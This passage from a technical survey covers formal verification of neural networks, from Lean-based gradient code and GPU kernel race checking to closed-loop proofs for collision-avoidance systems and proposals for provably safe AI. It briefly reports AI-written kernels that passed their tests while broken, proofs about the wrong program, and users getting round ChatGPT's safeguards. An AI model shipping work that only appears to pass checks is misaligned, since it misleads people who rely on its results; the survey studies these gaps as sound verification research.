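where G is the graph, Φ the property, C the certificate and ⟦G⟧ the function that Lean's definitions assign to the graph. The checker compares tags, sizes and the order of operations, and then confirms the bounds at each step. It would reject the certificate from the example above, because h2 is a ReLU in TorchLean's graph and the certificate treats it as a plain subtraction.

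The gap between the verified model and the code that runs reopens when the network is imported from outside Lean. In a test on 30 benchmark problems about digit classifiers, no theorem covers the Python script that converted the exported networks into files Lean could read. Lean's own bound calculations proved at most 6 of the 30 properties. α-CROWN, running outside Lean, reached 13, but George and colleagues accept its GPU results only after Lean has rechecked them.

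Nearly all the fast code also remains trusted. TorchLean can call GPU routines for matrix multiplication, sums, convolution, pooling, Fourier transforms, softmax, normalization, attention, table lookups and the scans that some sequence models use. For each routine, a user must assume that its result agrees with the 32-bit version of the Lean definition, under conditions on sizes, memory layout, rounding and the order of addition. Tests support this assumption, but there is no Lean proof of it.

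FlashAttention computes attention in small tiles so the processor never has to store the full table of attention weights. According to LeanDojo's *TorchLean API*, the Lean definition specifies only the result a FlashAttention kernel must produce. It does not model the loops over tiles, which are the difficult part to program.

### Printing the code from the proof's own datatype

A code generator can start from a correct theorem and still print an operation that multiplies along the wrong axis. To prevent the code and the proof from drifting apart, Koonce represents the backward pass in *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* as a value of a small Lean datatype. Three of its building blocks are:

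- `cotangent`, the list v of derivatives that arrives from the next layer
- `dotGeneral W e`, which multiplies the result of e by the table W
- `selectPos x e`, which keeps the i-th entry of the result of e if x_i > 0 and replaces it with 0 otherwise

For a dense layer with weights W, the whole backward pass is `dotGeneral W cotangent`. A function called the denotation interprets this expression mathematically, as a map from the cotangent v to the list whose i-th entry is Σ_j W_ij · v_j. This entry is the derivative with respect to the i-th input, because Koonce's W has a row for each input and a column for each output, the reverse of the earlier formula for a linear layer. Another function, the printer, turns the same expression into a line of StableHLO, a text format for machine-learning programs that the IREE compiler can read.

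The bridge theorem for the dense layer connects the denotation to the layer's verified backward function:

⟦dotGeneral W cotangent⟧(v) = backward(x, v)

The proof is "rfl", because both sides unfold to the same multiplication. The backward function here is an explicit formula, and a separate theorem proves that the formula gives the true derivatives. So "rfl" is not a warning sign here, as it was where Koonce had defined a backward function as the sum it was supposed to equal. The bridge for ReLU needs a longer proof and the usual condition that no input is zero. Another theorem shows that plugging one of these graphs into another has the same effect as composing their functions, so the bridges for single layers combine into one for a whole network.

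Koonce sorts the resulting guarantees into three classes:

1. Lean has proved that the datatype's denotation equals the true gradient over the real numbers.
2. The compiler's input matches the datatype by construction, because it is a printout of the same value.
3. Only tests support the claims that the printed text means what the denotation says and that IREE translates it correctly.

For the third class, a script compiles the printed code for an ordinary processor and for a GPU, runs it, and compares the results with a separate NumPy calculation. The GPU results agree with NumPy's to about one part in a million. A second test compares the derivatives for nine kinds of layer with those that JAX computes automatically.

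The second class is weaker than its name suggests, because a printer that wrote the wrong axis for every multiplication would still produce a printout of the verified value. Nobody can prove the printer correct yet, because StableHLO text has no formal semantics. But Koonce's printer is small, while a conventional generator has thousands of lines of unverified code in its place. A bug in the printer would affect every network that uses the same operation, so tests would probably expose it quickly.

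### Why tests miss bugs in GPU kernels

Neither TorchLean nor Koonce's printer covers the GPU kernel, where a new kind of error can occur. A GPU runs thousands of threads, which execute the same code on different data and exchange results through memory. Suppose a memory cell holds 0, thread 0 writes 1 to it, and thread 1 reads it. If the threads wait for each other at a barrier between the write and the read, thread 1 always reads 1. Without the barrier, there is a data race, and thread 1 reads 0 or 1 depending on which thread is faster.

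Wu, Vennam and colleagues (2026), in *SentryWard*, found a race in an attention kernel from the FlashMLA library. Two groups of threads exchanged numbers through a buffer, and after the last exchange the kernel reused the buffer without a barrier. The kernel passed all 1,534 of its tests, but 637 of them gave wrong outputs when Wu and colleagues delayed one group's final read. With an extra barrier, all 1,534 passed despite the delay.

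Kernels written by AI also have simpler faults. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shrestha (2026) re-examined 2,638 that had passed a public system's own tests and found that 39.5% were broken regardless of the error tolerance chosen. The usual test runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one size, so it can miss a kernel that fails at other sizes or gives different results from run to run.

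### Proofs about GPU instructions in Lean

Most code for Nvidia GPUs passes through PTX, an intermediate instruction set, before Nvidia's program ptxas translates it into machine code. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) defines the meaning of PTX programs in Lean. In its model each thread runs separately, and an "oracle" supplies every value that the thread receives from outside, such as a number it reads from memory. The oracle may at first supply any values, but the rules of Nvidia's memory model then exclude every combination that the threads' writes could not have produced. A kernel is correct if every remaining run that finishes leaves the right result in memory.

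Their smallest example has two threads and a counter that starts at 0. Each thread adds 1 to the counter in one indivisible step and receives the counter's old value. A thread that receives 0 writes 1 to a cell x, and a thread that receives 1 writes 2 to a cell y. The oracle could at first return 5 to both threads. But the memory rules put the two additions in some order, so the first must read the starting value 0 and the second must read the 1 that the first wrote. One thread therefore receives 0 and the other 1, and the run always ends with x = 1, y = 2 and the counter at 2, whichever thread goes first.

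Koska and colleagues also prove that at least one run finishes. Without this proof, a mistake in the rules could exclude every run and make the theorem vacuous.

Koska and colleagues verified nine kernels this way, including matrix multiplications, a simple version of FlashAttention, and a sequence of three kernels that sends each input to one of two small expert networks. The nine kernels have 454 instructions and needed 34,034 lines of proof, written with the help of AI. A single matrix multiplication that overlaps copying with arithmetic took almost 17,000 of those lines. They wrote the PTX by hand to keep it simple, and expect the output of real compilers to be harder to verify. The model treats all numbers as exact real numbers, and the theorems do not rule out a kernel running forever.

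The theorems also assume that a kernel never does anything PTX leaves undefined, such as reading from a misaligned address. This is difficult to prove because ptxas may reorder instructions. Suppose x and y start at 0. Thread 0 reads x, does something undefined if the value is 1, and then writes 1 to y, while thread 1 copies y into x. In the order written, thread 0 always reads 0, because x cannot become 1 until thread 0 has written to y. If ptxas moves that write ahead of the read of x, thread 1 can copy the 1 into x before thread 0 reads it, and thread 0 then does the undefined operation.

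### Checking the kernels in existing libraries

Wu and colleagues built an automatic verifier, SentryWard, for compiled PTX from widely used libraries. The user fixes the size of every table and the number of threads, so every loop has a known length. SentryWard simulates one run to find which barriers release which threads, then checks that the pattern is the same in all other runs. This gives a graph of which events must happen before which others. The graph must order any two events that touch the same memory if at least one of them writes. If it does, every read returns the same value in every run, so SentryWard can express each output as a formula in the inputs and compare it with the formula for a PyTorch version.

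Of 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, SentryWard verified 105, in a median time of 15 seconds. It flagged 64 for possible errors and could not handle 17 because their branches depended on the data. For two more, it could not prove that the kernel matched the PyTorch version, and both contained real errors. The last one exceeded the analysis limits. The findings led to fixes in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM, which are all widely used.

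Each result covers a single configuration, so a different table size needs a new run. SentryWard also assumes that every write is visible to all threads at once, although real GPUs can delay this. It compares the formulas over the real numbers. Wu and colleagues proved their method correct on paper, but no proof kernel checks its answers. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, by Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, describes Volta, an earlier equivalence checker for PTX that also needs sizes and branches to be known in advance.

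A flagged kernel may still give correct results. One CUTLASS kernel could release a piece of memory before a read from it had finished. The current compiler happens to insert the missing wait, so the machine code is correct, but PTX does not guarantee that the next version of the compiler will insert it.

Wu and colleagues also used the tool to delete synchronization that a particular configuration did not need. They removed 37.7% of the synchronization steps that 95 kernels executed, but the typical affected kernel ran only 1% faster. That is a small gain for giving up a safety margin that would help if one of the tool's assumptions were false.

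TensorLean, a project from Columbia University and the company CertiK, also starts from unmodified library code and compiles it to PTX. It was released as a website and a code repository. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that it proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and that checking the other 66 revealed 38 bugs. The instances include every kernel of FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4, and 23 of the bugs were in FlashAttention. A race in FlashAttention-4 had not shown up in 17,760 test runs. In two of the bugs, a compiler had translated a program wrongly.

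TensorLean proves four properties: the kernel has no data races, it finishes, its output is within a stated tolerance, and it leaves all other memory unchanged. To establish the tolerance, it proves that the kernel and its specification agree exactly over the real numbers, then bounds the rounding error. Its theorems are stronger than those of Koska and colleagues, which cover neither rounding nor termination.

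### Kernels and proofs written by AI

ProofWright (2025) uses a language model to annotate kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's version of C++ for GPUs. The annotations specify which thread may use which memory, and VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, checks them. On the first level of KernelBench, a set of kernel-writing tasks for AI, ProofWright showed that 74% of the AI-written kernels had no memory errors or races. It could also prove that some kernels compute the right function, but only kernels that process each number separately. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) points out that a language model also translates the kernel into Rocq for this proof. A bad translation would produce another valid proof about the wrong program.

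Browne and colleagues instead use a fixed program for the translation and TorchLean's definitions for the PyTorch side. Their Lean proofs are about a version of the kernel in which the threads take turns. The proofs apply to the parallel kernel only if it has no races, which VerCors has to establish. They gave two AI models 30 KernelBench problems, with five attempts at each problem.

| Model | Lean proof | VerCors proof | Both |
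|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 23 | 11 |

For eight of the problems that Claude Opus 5 attempted, Lean accepted a theorem about a sequential program that nobody has shown to match the parallel one. A kernel can still be safe despite such a failure. In one case the kernel was fine from the start, and the model only had to state the sizes of the arrays.

The proofs compare 32-bit results bit for bit, so they expose differences that proofs over the real numbers cannot detect. Floating-point formats have both 0 and −0, and one ReLU kernel returned −0 where the specification gives 0. That difference rarely matters, but a softmax kernel had a more serious fault. It computed the largest score with a function that skips NaN, the marker for a meaningless result such as 0/0, whereas the specification propagates NaN. A NaN in the output is often the first sign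 that an earlier step has failed, so a kernel that drops it can hide the failure.

Lean has no bit-exact definition of the GPU's exponential function, so Browne and colleagues leave it as an unknown function. They can still prove a sigmoid kernel exactly equal to its specification because both apply that function to the same number and then do the same arithmetic. The theorem carries over to real hardware only if the kernel and the specification call the same exponential routine, which they may not do when one runs on an ordinary processor and the other on a GPU. Exact equality also requires a matrix multiplication kernel to add its products in the same order as the specification. A fast kernel that adds them in another order would fail, even if its results were just as accurate.

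*LARK* (2026) also uses Lean to check AI-written kernels against PyTorch specifications, and requires a proof that each kernel has no races. It verified nine of ten kernels adapted from production code. The tenth, a softmax kernel from the llm.c project, contained a real race. The kernel discards the value the threads race over, so comparing outputs could not have revealed the race.

In Kuiper, a language for GPU programming, people or AI agents write the kernel and its proof together. Its developers used AI agents to write verified kernels for all 100 tasks on KernelBench's first level, which shows that proofs are now practical, at least for small kernels. The proofs are about Kuiper programs and don't cover the translation into GPU code, which must still be trusted.

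Some proofs cover only safety. *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust* (Pasham, 2026) presents an early version of a tool that uses Lean to prove that no thread reads or writes outside an array's bounds, races with another thread, or waits forever at a barrier that other threads never reach. The tool does not check that the kernel computes the right result, so a kernel that subtracts where it should add would still pass.

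### What remains between the proofs and the hardware

All of these projects leave ptxas and the processor itself unverified. Each also has assumptions of its own.

| Project | What the proof is about | Numbers | What else people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | CUDA | real numbers or integers | the AI's translation into Rocq, VerCors |
| Browne and colleagues | a small part of CUDA | 32-bit | the translator, an automatic solver, VerCors, the CUDA compiler |
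| Koska and colleagues | hand-written PTX | real numbers | the Lean model of PTX, no undefined behaviour |
| Wu and colleagues | compiled PTX of fixed size | real numbers | SentryWard, its solver, its simple memory model |
| TensorLean | compiled PTX | real numbers plus a rounding bound | its model of PTX, two automatic solvers |

Koska and colleagues suggest using TorchLean's graphs as the specifications for PTX kernels, much as Browne and colleagues already do for CUDA. Theorems about the kernels could then replace TorchLean's assumptions about its GPU routines one at a time. These theorems would have to use the same layout, padding and masks as TorchLean's own theorems, or the proof would again be about the wrong graph. They would also have to use the same arithmetic, because a PTX proof over the real numbers does not establish TorchLean's assumption that a routine matches a 32-bit definition.

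Proving properties of the final machine code would remove ptxas from the trusted base, and the order in which ptxas had put the instructions would be known. Koska and colleagues consider this promising, but Nvidia has not fully documented the machine code.

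## Why verified parts do not make a verified system

Suppose someone had verified every step down to the machine code, so that the chip in the braking machine computed exactly the function in the theorem. The machine could still fail to brake in time. The theorem covers the network's output for certain inputs, but safety also depends on which inputs the machine sends the network and what it does with the outputs.

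### The composition rule

A theorem about a component usually has an assumption A about the input and a guarantee G about the output:

∀x: A(x) ⇒ G(x, f(x))

A theorem about the system also requires proofs that the system only ever gives the component inputs that satisfy A, and that outputs satisfying G keep the system safe. These two proofs tend to depend on each other, because a controller may get sensible inputs only while the system is safe, and the system may stay safe only while the controller works. Induction solves this problem. If the system starts in a safe state, and every step from a safe state leads to a safe state, then the system is safe after any number of steps.

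Take a cart on a short rail. Its position s is 0 in the middle and must stay between −1 and 1. Once a second, a neural network reads s and outputs a command u, and the cart moves to

s′ = s + 0.5u

Suppose a verifier proves that |u| ≤ 1 for every s between −1 and 1. This bound rules out large commands, but it does not keep the cart on the rail. A network that always outputs 1 satisfies the bound, yet starting from 0, it moves the cart to 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, which is off the rail.

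A more useful lemma is that u is always within 0.2 of −s, so that the network steers the cart back towards the middle. Then u = −s + d for some d between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives

s′ = 0.5s + 0.5d

If |s| ≤ 1, then |s′| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The cart is still on the rail, so the lemma applies at the next step, and by induction the cart never leaves the rail.

Now suppose the sensor has an error e, so the network receives s + e and its output is within 0.2 of −(s + e). The bound becomes

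|s′| ≤ 0.6 + 0.5|e|

This is at most 1 if |e| ≤ 0.8. The lemma also has to cover more inputs, because a cart at position 1 can now produce a reading of 1.8.

If |e| can exceed 0.8, the proof fails, and the cart can leave the rail. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.9 too low and the network always outputs 0.2 more than the negative of that reading. The cart then moves from 0 to 0.55, 0.825, 0.9625 and 1.03. The lemma about the network holds at every step. The limit of 0.8 is a fact about the sensor, so nobody can establish it by studying the network.

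### Aircraft that collide despite verified networks

The bound |u| ≤ 1 is an open-loop property, meaning it concerns the network alone. Whether the cart stays on the rail depends on how the network and its surroundings affect each other over time, which makes staying on the rail a closed-loop property.

The best-studied example of the difference between verified parts and a verified system is a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks that verifiers have long used as a benchmark. The networks come from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn. Its developers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Researchers compressed an early version of the table into 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. The system switches between the networks depending on its previous advice and on how soon the two aircraft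 could be at the same height. It can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or report "clear of conflict".

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a verifier for such networks and tested it on ten properties. It proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft, the intruder, is directly ahead and approaching. It also found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the table, confirming a problem people had already seen in simulations. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) described proofs that a network avoids all wrong answers, or at least particular ones, in each of 177 input regions. The plan was to use these results as contracts in a later proof about the whole system.

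All of these properties are about a network's output for a single input. They don't cover how far an aircraft turns in a second, or what the system will advise a second later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They assumed the most favourable conditions possible: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows all advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight ahead at a constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision, with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and no vertical separation, and calculated backwards to see whether the aircraft could have got there from outside the system's range of about 11.5 miles. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks.

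They divided the near-collisions into about 1.27 million cases, and the search usually took less than a minute to find one that could occur. When they replayed such cases without the rounding, the original networks also led to near-collisions.

The property that *Reluplex* proved doesn't require the system to advise a turn early enough or in a useful direction, so it does not rule out two kinds of failure. When a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft, the system may advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still cannot get out of the way in time. The system may also turn an aircraft back when it is already moving out of the intruder's path.

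A third case probably has a more mundane cause, the way the angle to the intruder is encoded. A few seconds before the near-collision, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as this angle jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

Bak and Tran proved safety for an aircraft that flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It covers a system that rounds its inputs, so it would apply to a real aircraft only if the aircraft rounded them the same way. When they tried speeds from 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they found a near-collision at 964.

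Simulations would have missed most of this. In 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, Bak and Tran found 17 near-collisions on average, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different heights, finding a single one took about 14 batches of that size. Even in 150 million simulated encounters at equal height, every near-collision involved an aircraft flying slower than 453 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882. But simulations of realistic encounters are still important for measuring how much the system reduces the total number of collisions, which it can do even if it causes a few that would not have happened otherwise.

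Closed-loop proofs had succeeded for simpler systems. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports safety proofs for two open-source imitations: HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, and VerticalCAS, which advises climbing or descending. Bak and Tran point out that one earlier proof for HorizontalCAS assumed each aircraft flew at a single fixed speed.

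Many closed-loop tools follow a system for only a limited number of steps. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) explains that a proof can cover unlimited time if it divides the possible states into finitely many regions and determines which regions can lead to which others. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) also covers unlimited time, but does so by reusing existing proofs about physical systems. These proofs often show that a controller is safe forever if its commands stay within an envelope, which is a set of allowed commands for each state. For the cart with a perfect sensor, the envelope at position s contains every u from −2 − 2s to 2 − 2s, because these are exactly the commands after which |s′| ≤ 1. A network can output any of these commands, for instance to give a smoother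 ride. The verifier then only has to prove that the network's output always lies in the envelope, which is an open-loop property.

Teuber and colleagues applied this to VerticalCAS, for which other researchers had already proved an envelope safe. They considered intruders in level flight and analysed eight cases, one for each previous piece of advice other than "clear of conflict". The networks are safe in two cases, where the previous advice was not to climb or not to descend. Each of the other six has between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of unsafe inputs. In one example, the system advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the intruder can climb or descend, the first two cases also have unsafe inputs.

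Whether the networks count as safe depends heavily on the assumptions. Teuber and colleagues note that earlier researchers had both proved and disproved the correctness of the VerticalCAS networks in special cases. These results do not show that aircraft in service are unsafe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which uses the same simplified systems as a test case, describes them as proof-of-concept implementations inspired by early prototypes.

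### Vehicle and the embedding gap

The angle that jumps from −π to π is an example of a wider problem. People describe the world in angles, metres and kilograms, while a network receives numbers that a program has converted into whatever form suits training. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, illustrate this with a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A sensor measures how far the car is from the middle, and a network uses the current reading x and the previous reading x_prev to calculate a change u in the car's sideways velocity. The car stays on the road if the network has this property:

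if |x| ≤ 3.25 and |x_prev| ≤ 3.25, then |u + 2x − x_prev| < 1.25

But the network never receives x. The program first converts each reading to a number between 0 and 1 by adding 4 and dividing by 8. If a and b are the converted readings, the same property becomes

if a and b are between 0.09375 and 0.90625, then 2.75 < 16a − 8b + u < 5.25

An engineer who knows about cars could check the first version, but would have trouble recognising the second as a statement about a road.

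Proof assistants are good at showing that the car is safe with any controller that has the property in metres, and verifiers are good at showing that a trained network has the converted property. Neither is well suited to showing that the converted property implies the one in metres, particularly for networks with thousands of inputs. Daggitt and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

The tool Vehicle is meant to close this gap. The user writes the property once, in metres, together with the conversion. From this text, Vehicle generates a loss function for training the network to have the property, queries in converted numbers for the verifier Marabou, and a statement in metres for a proof assistant. Without such a tool, people write the property separately for each program and rely on their own judgement that the versions agree.

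The rest of the proof for the car is short. Every second, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed. Each sensor reading is off by at most 0.25. Let d stand for u + 2x − x_prev, so that |d| < 1.25. After replacing each reading by the true position plus an error, all the positions and velocities cancel, and the car's next position is

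(change in wind) − 2 · (current sensor error) + (previous sensor error) + d

This is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3 in either direction, so the car stays on the road. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the network's property applies again. The argument has no slack. If the sensor could be off by 0.3, the sum would be 3.15, and the proof would fail even though the network had not changed.

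Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, express the composition rule in one line:

ψ(N) and (∀f: ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))))

N is the network, S is the ordinary software around it, and W is a model of the world. ψ is the property of the network, and Φ is the safety of the whole system. Daggitt and colleagues point out that Teuber and colleagues had combined the proof about the network with the proof about the system on paper, so no program checked that both used the same ψ. With Vehicle, both proofs start from the same text. Daggitt and colleagues proved the theorem about the car in four proof assistants: Agda, Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra.

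Their second example is a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. The network receives the concentration of the drug in the blood, along with the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The concentration from each dose rises to a peak and then falls. Marabou verified that the network always satisfies

current concentration + peak from the new dose ≤ safe limit

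A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines shows that the concentration then never exceeds the limit, however many doses the patient gets. The proof requires enough time between doses for each one to reach its peak before the next. After its peak, the amount left from a dose can only fall, so the total can't be higher than the sum in the formula.

This theorem only rules out overdoses. A network that always outputs a dose of zero would satisfy it but leave the patient untreated. The model treats the body as a single container of well-mixed blood. The model also gives the network the exact drug concentration, whereas a real device would have to measure or estimate it with some error.

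Both examples still require trusting several programs. Rocq and Imandra treat the network as an unknown function, and Vehicle adds ψ(N) as an axiom, while in Isabelle it is a hypothesis. The proof kernel does not check Marabou's answer in any of the three, so both Vehicle and Marabou are part of the trusted base. Daggitt and colleagues hope to replace trust in Marabou with certificates that the proof assistants can check. The proof is also about exact real numbers and does not account for rounding.

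Vehicle does protect against one common accident, in which someone retrains the network after it has been verified. It stores a fingerprint of the network file that Marabou verified, and in Agda and Rocq the proof can compare this fingerprint with the current file. If the network has been retrained, the comparison fails. The Isabelle and Imandra versions don't have this check yet.

### Where verified software has failed

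Ordinary verified software has existed for longer than verified networks, so there is more evidence about where it goes wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even if some of them crash. They found 16 bugs:

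| Where the bug was | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and the disk | 11 |
| Tools that run the verification | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code broke an assumption of the verified part. For example, the algorithm in the Chapar system relies on every message arriving exactly once, but the connecting code sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated message could make a server replace new data with old. In the Verdi system, the connecting code was written to handle only client requests that arrive in one piece, and the server crashed when one didn't.

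The tool bugs were rarer but more worrying. Two of them could make a wrong program appear to pass verification, for instance if the operating system interrupted the verifier at a bad moment.

The zero in the table is good evidence that the proofs worked. Protocols of this kind are notoriously hard to get right, and Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for mistakes in them. They also found many protocol bugs among the known bugs of mature systems without proofs. The study covers only three systems, all research prototypes, so it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often connecting code fails.

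seL4, the verified operating-system core, has avoided some of these surprises by listing its assumptions and then trying to shorten the list. The original paper, *seL4*, assumed that the compiler was correct. For moderate levels of optimisation, an automatic tool now proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so seL4 no longer has to trust the compiler. People review the remaining unproved code by hand. Within its assumptions, the proof rules out whole classes of common faults, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. But Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proof, warns that users may expect things from seL4 that the proved properties don't include.

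The compression library lean-zip is a more recent example, and AI did much of the work on it. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), the Lean developer Kim Morrison built it in about two months, over roughly 660 sessions with Claude Code.

In a March 2026 talk, de Moura presented the result as a proof "that the code is correct", but the main theorem guarantees only that data survive compression and decompression unchanged. A compressor and decompressor that each returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it does not show that the compressed files are smaller or that other programs can open them. The evidence for that comes from tests, which the library passed.

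Both bugs that an AI agent found in April were outside what the theorem covered. The original report, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, explains how they worked. Each entry in a ZIP file lists its compressed size, which a program reading the file can't assume is correct. The part of lean-zip that reads ZIP files had no theorems, and it used this number without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file could therefore list a size of several exabytes, and the program would run out of memory and crash.

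If the file's stated size was the largest possible, 2^64 − 1 bytes, the result was worse. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. It added these as 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2^64 − 1, so the sum was 23. The runtime then read the file into those 23 bytes and overwrote whatever came after them. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and other programs could trigger it too. The release notes from Lean (2026) list a fix in version 4.28.1, dated 14 April, after which such a request causes an ordinary out-of-memory error.

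A single check in the ZIP reader would have prevented both problems in lean-zip. The runtime worked only for requests of a reasonable size, and nobody had proved that the reader would make only such requests. This is the same mistake as using a sensor with an error of 0.9 on the cart.

The agent found no memory faults in the verified code in about 19 hours with 16 test programs running in parallel. It didn't know the code was verified, because all the theorems had been removed from it first. The result is partly due to the Lean language, which prevents most memory faults even in programs without proofs. The tests also mainly checked for crashes, so they are weaker evidence about whether the decompressed data was correct, which is the property the theorem covers.

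### Assurance cases

Engineers who have to convince a regulator or a customer that a system is safe often write an assurance case. This is a structured argument that starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims, until there is evidence for each one. Proofs can supply some of the evidence. For the cart, the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
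|---|---|---|
| If all the other claims hold, the cart stays on the rail | machine-checked proof by induction | a mistake in the formal statement |
| For readings from −1.8 to 1.8, the exact output is within 0.199 of the negative of the reading | verifier's answer with a checked certificate | someone retrains the network |
| Rounding changes the output by at most 0.001 | proved error bound | new hardware or a new library |
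| A command u moves the cart by 0.5u | measurements on the cart | a heavy load or worn wheels |
| The sensor error is never above 0.8 | calibration tests | dirt, age or a loose cable |

The table shows what must be redone after a change. Retraining the network requires a new certificate and probably a new bound on the rounding error, but the proof by induction is still valid. If the sensor is replaced, none of the proofs needs to change as long as the new one also stays within 0.8.

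Testers can also use the proofs to decide where to look for bugs. Fonseca and colleagues built testing tools that skip the verified code and mainly test the code connected to it. These tools can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

But tests can't establish "never". Suppose engineers take 10,000 independent readings under realistic conditions and never see an error above 0.8. They can conclude with 95% confidence that such errors occur in fewer than about 3 out of 10,000 readings. The cart takes a reading every second, so there could still be about one bad reading an hour. Most would do no harm, because the cart would also have to be near the end of the rail, but the proof no longer rules out an accident. The argument is therefore only about as strong as the evidence for its weakest claim, and another proof about the network would not help.

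A wide margin helps much more. If the largest error in the 10,000 readings is 0.05, then an error of 0.8 would require the sensor to break, which engineers can handle separately, for example by adding a second sensor and making the cart stop whenever the two readings disagree by too much. Stopping is always safe because the cart stays where it is when u = 0.

An aircraft can't stop in the air, so it needs a second controller that can take over. Teuber and colleagues suggest that their complete list of unsafe regions could help engineers build one, since it shows where the network must not be in charge. The assurance case then also needs evidence for the second controller and for the program that decides when to switch.

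## Whether proofs could cover the safety of a whole AI system

The cart was easy to prove safe because people agree on what counts as an accident and one equation describes how the cart moves. Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems that write software, run laboratories or manage power grids. They argue that tests won't be enough once AI can search for flaws better than people can.

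### Provably safe systems

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) presents the most ambitious version of this idea. It relies on the ability of a small program to check proofs from an untrusted source. A checker for Metamath, a very simple proof language, needs only 300 lines of Python. If the checker is correct and the axioms are true, even a superintelligent AI can't get it to accept a false theorem.

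Tegmark and Omohundro want to build this check into hardware. Processors would run only software that carries a proof that it meets its specification. Drones, DNA synthesizers and chip factories would require a proof before doing anything dangerous, and tampering with them would erase their cryptographic keys. In one scenario, a terrorist group uses AI to design a deadly virus, orders the DNA from a laboratory and spreads the virus with drones. The design software, the synthesizer and the drones would each not work without a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past all three.

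Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, partly because of Gödel's completeness theorem. Under this theorem, any claim that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

If a computer with finitely many states and known rules is safe, a proof of its safety exists, because somebody could in principle check every state, and the list of checks would be a proof. But that proof may be far too long to write down. For a machine in the physical world, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation. For example, if the axioms don't limit the error of a cart's sensor, nobody can prove that the cart is safe, even if the actual sensor is excellent.

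Their practical argument is stronger. A failure that happens once in a billion random tests is rare in ordinary use, but an attacker will search for it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of designs that also allows guarantees about probabilities. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. Each design has three parts:

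- a world model, which predicts how the AI's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those predictions are
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model

The guarantee can take the form

P_W(the system violates S) ≤ δ

where W is the world model, S is the specification and δ is the risk that people have agreed to accept. This resembles the composition rule for the cart, but W now has to describe everything the AI could affect that matters for safety.

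Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part. On the scale for world models, a trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom, and a model proven to follow from the laws of physics is near the top. The scale for verifiers has eleven levels, from no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three count as strong guarantees. Tests rank low because they miss too much. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

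A simple calculation shows how an imperfect world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 92% over a day and practically zero over a year. The system may be much safer than that, but the proof doesn't establish it.

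### Proofs about the network, its code or its gate

A proof of AI safety could be about the AI's neural network, software the AI writes, or a gate that the AI's actions must pass.

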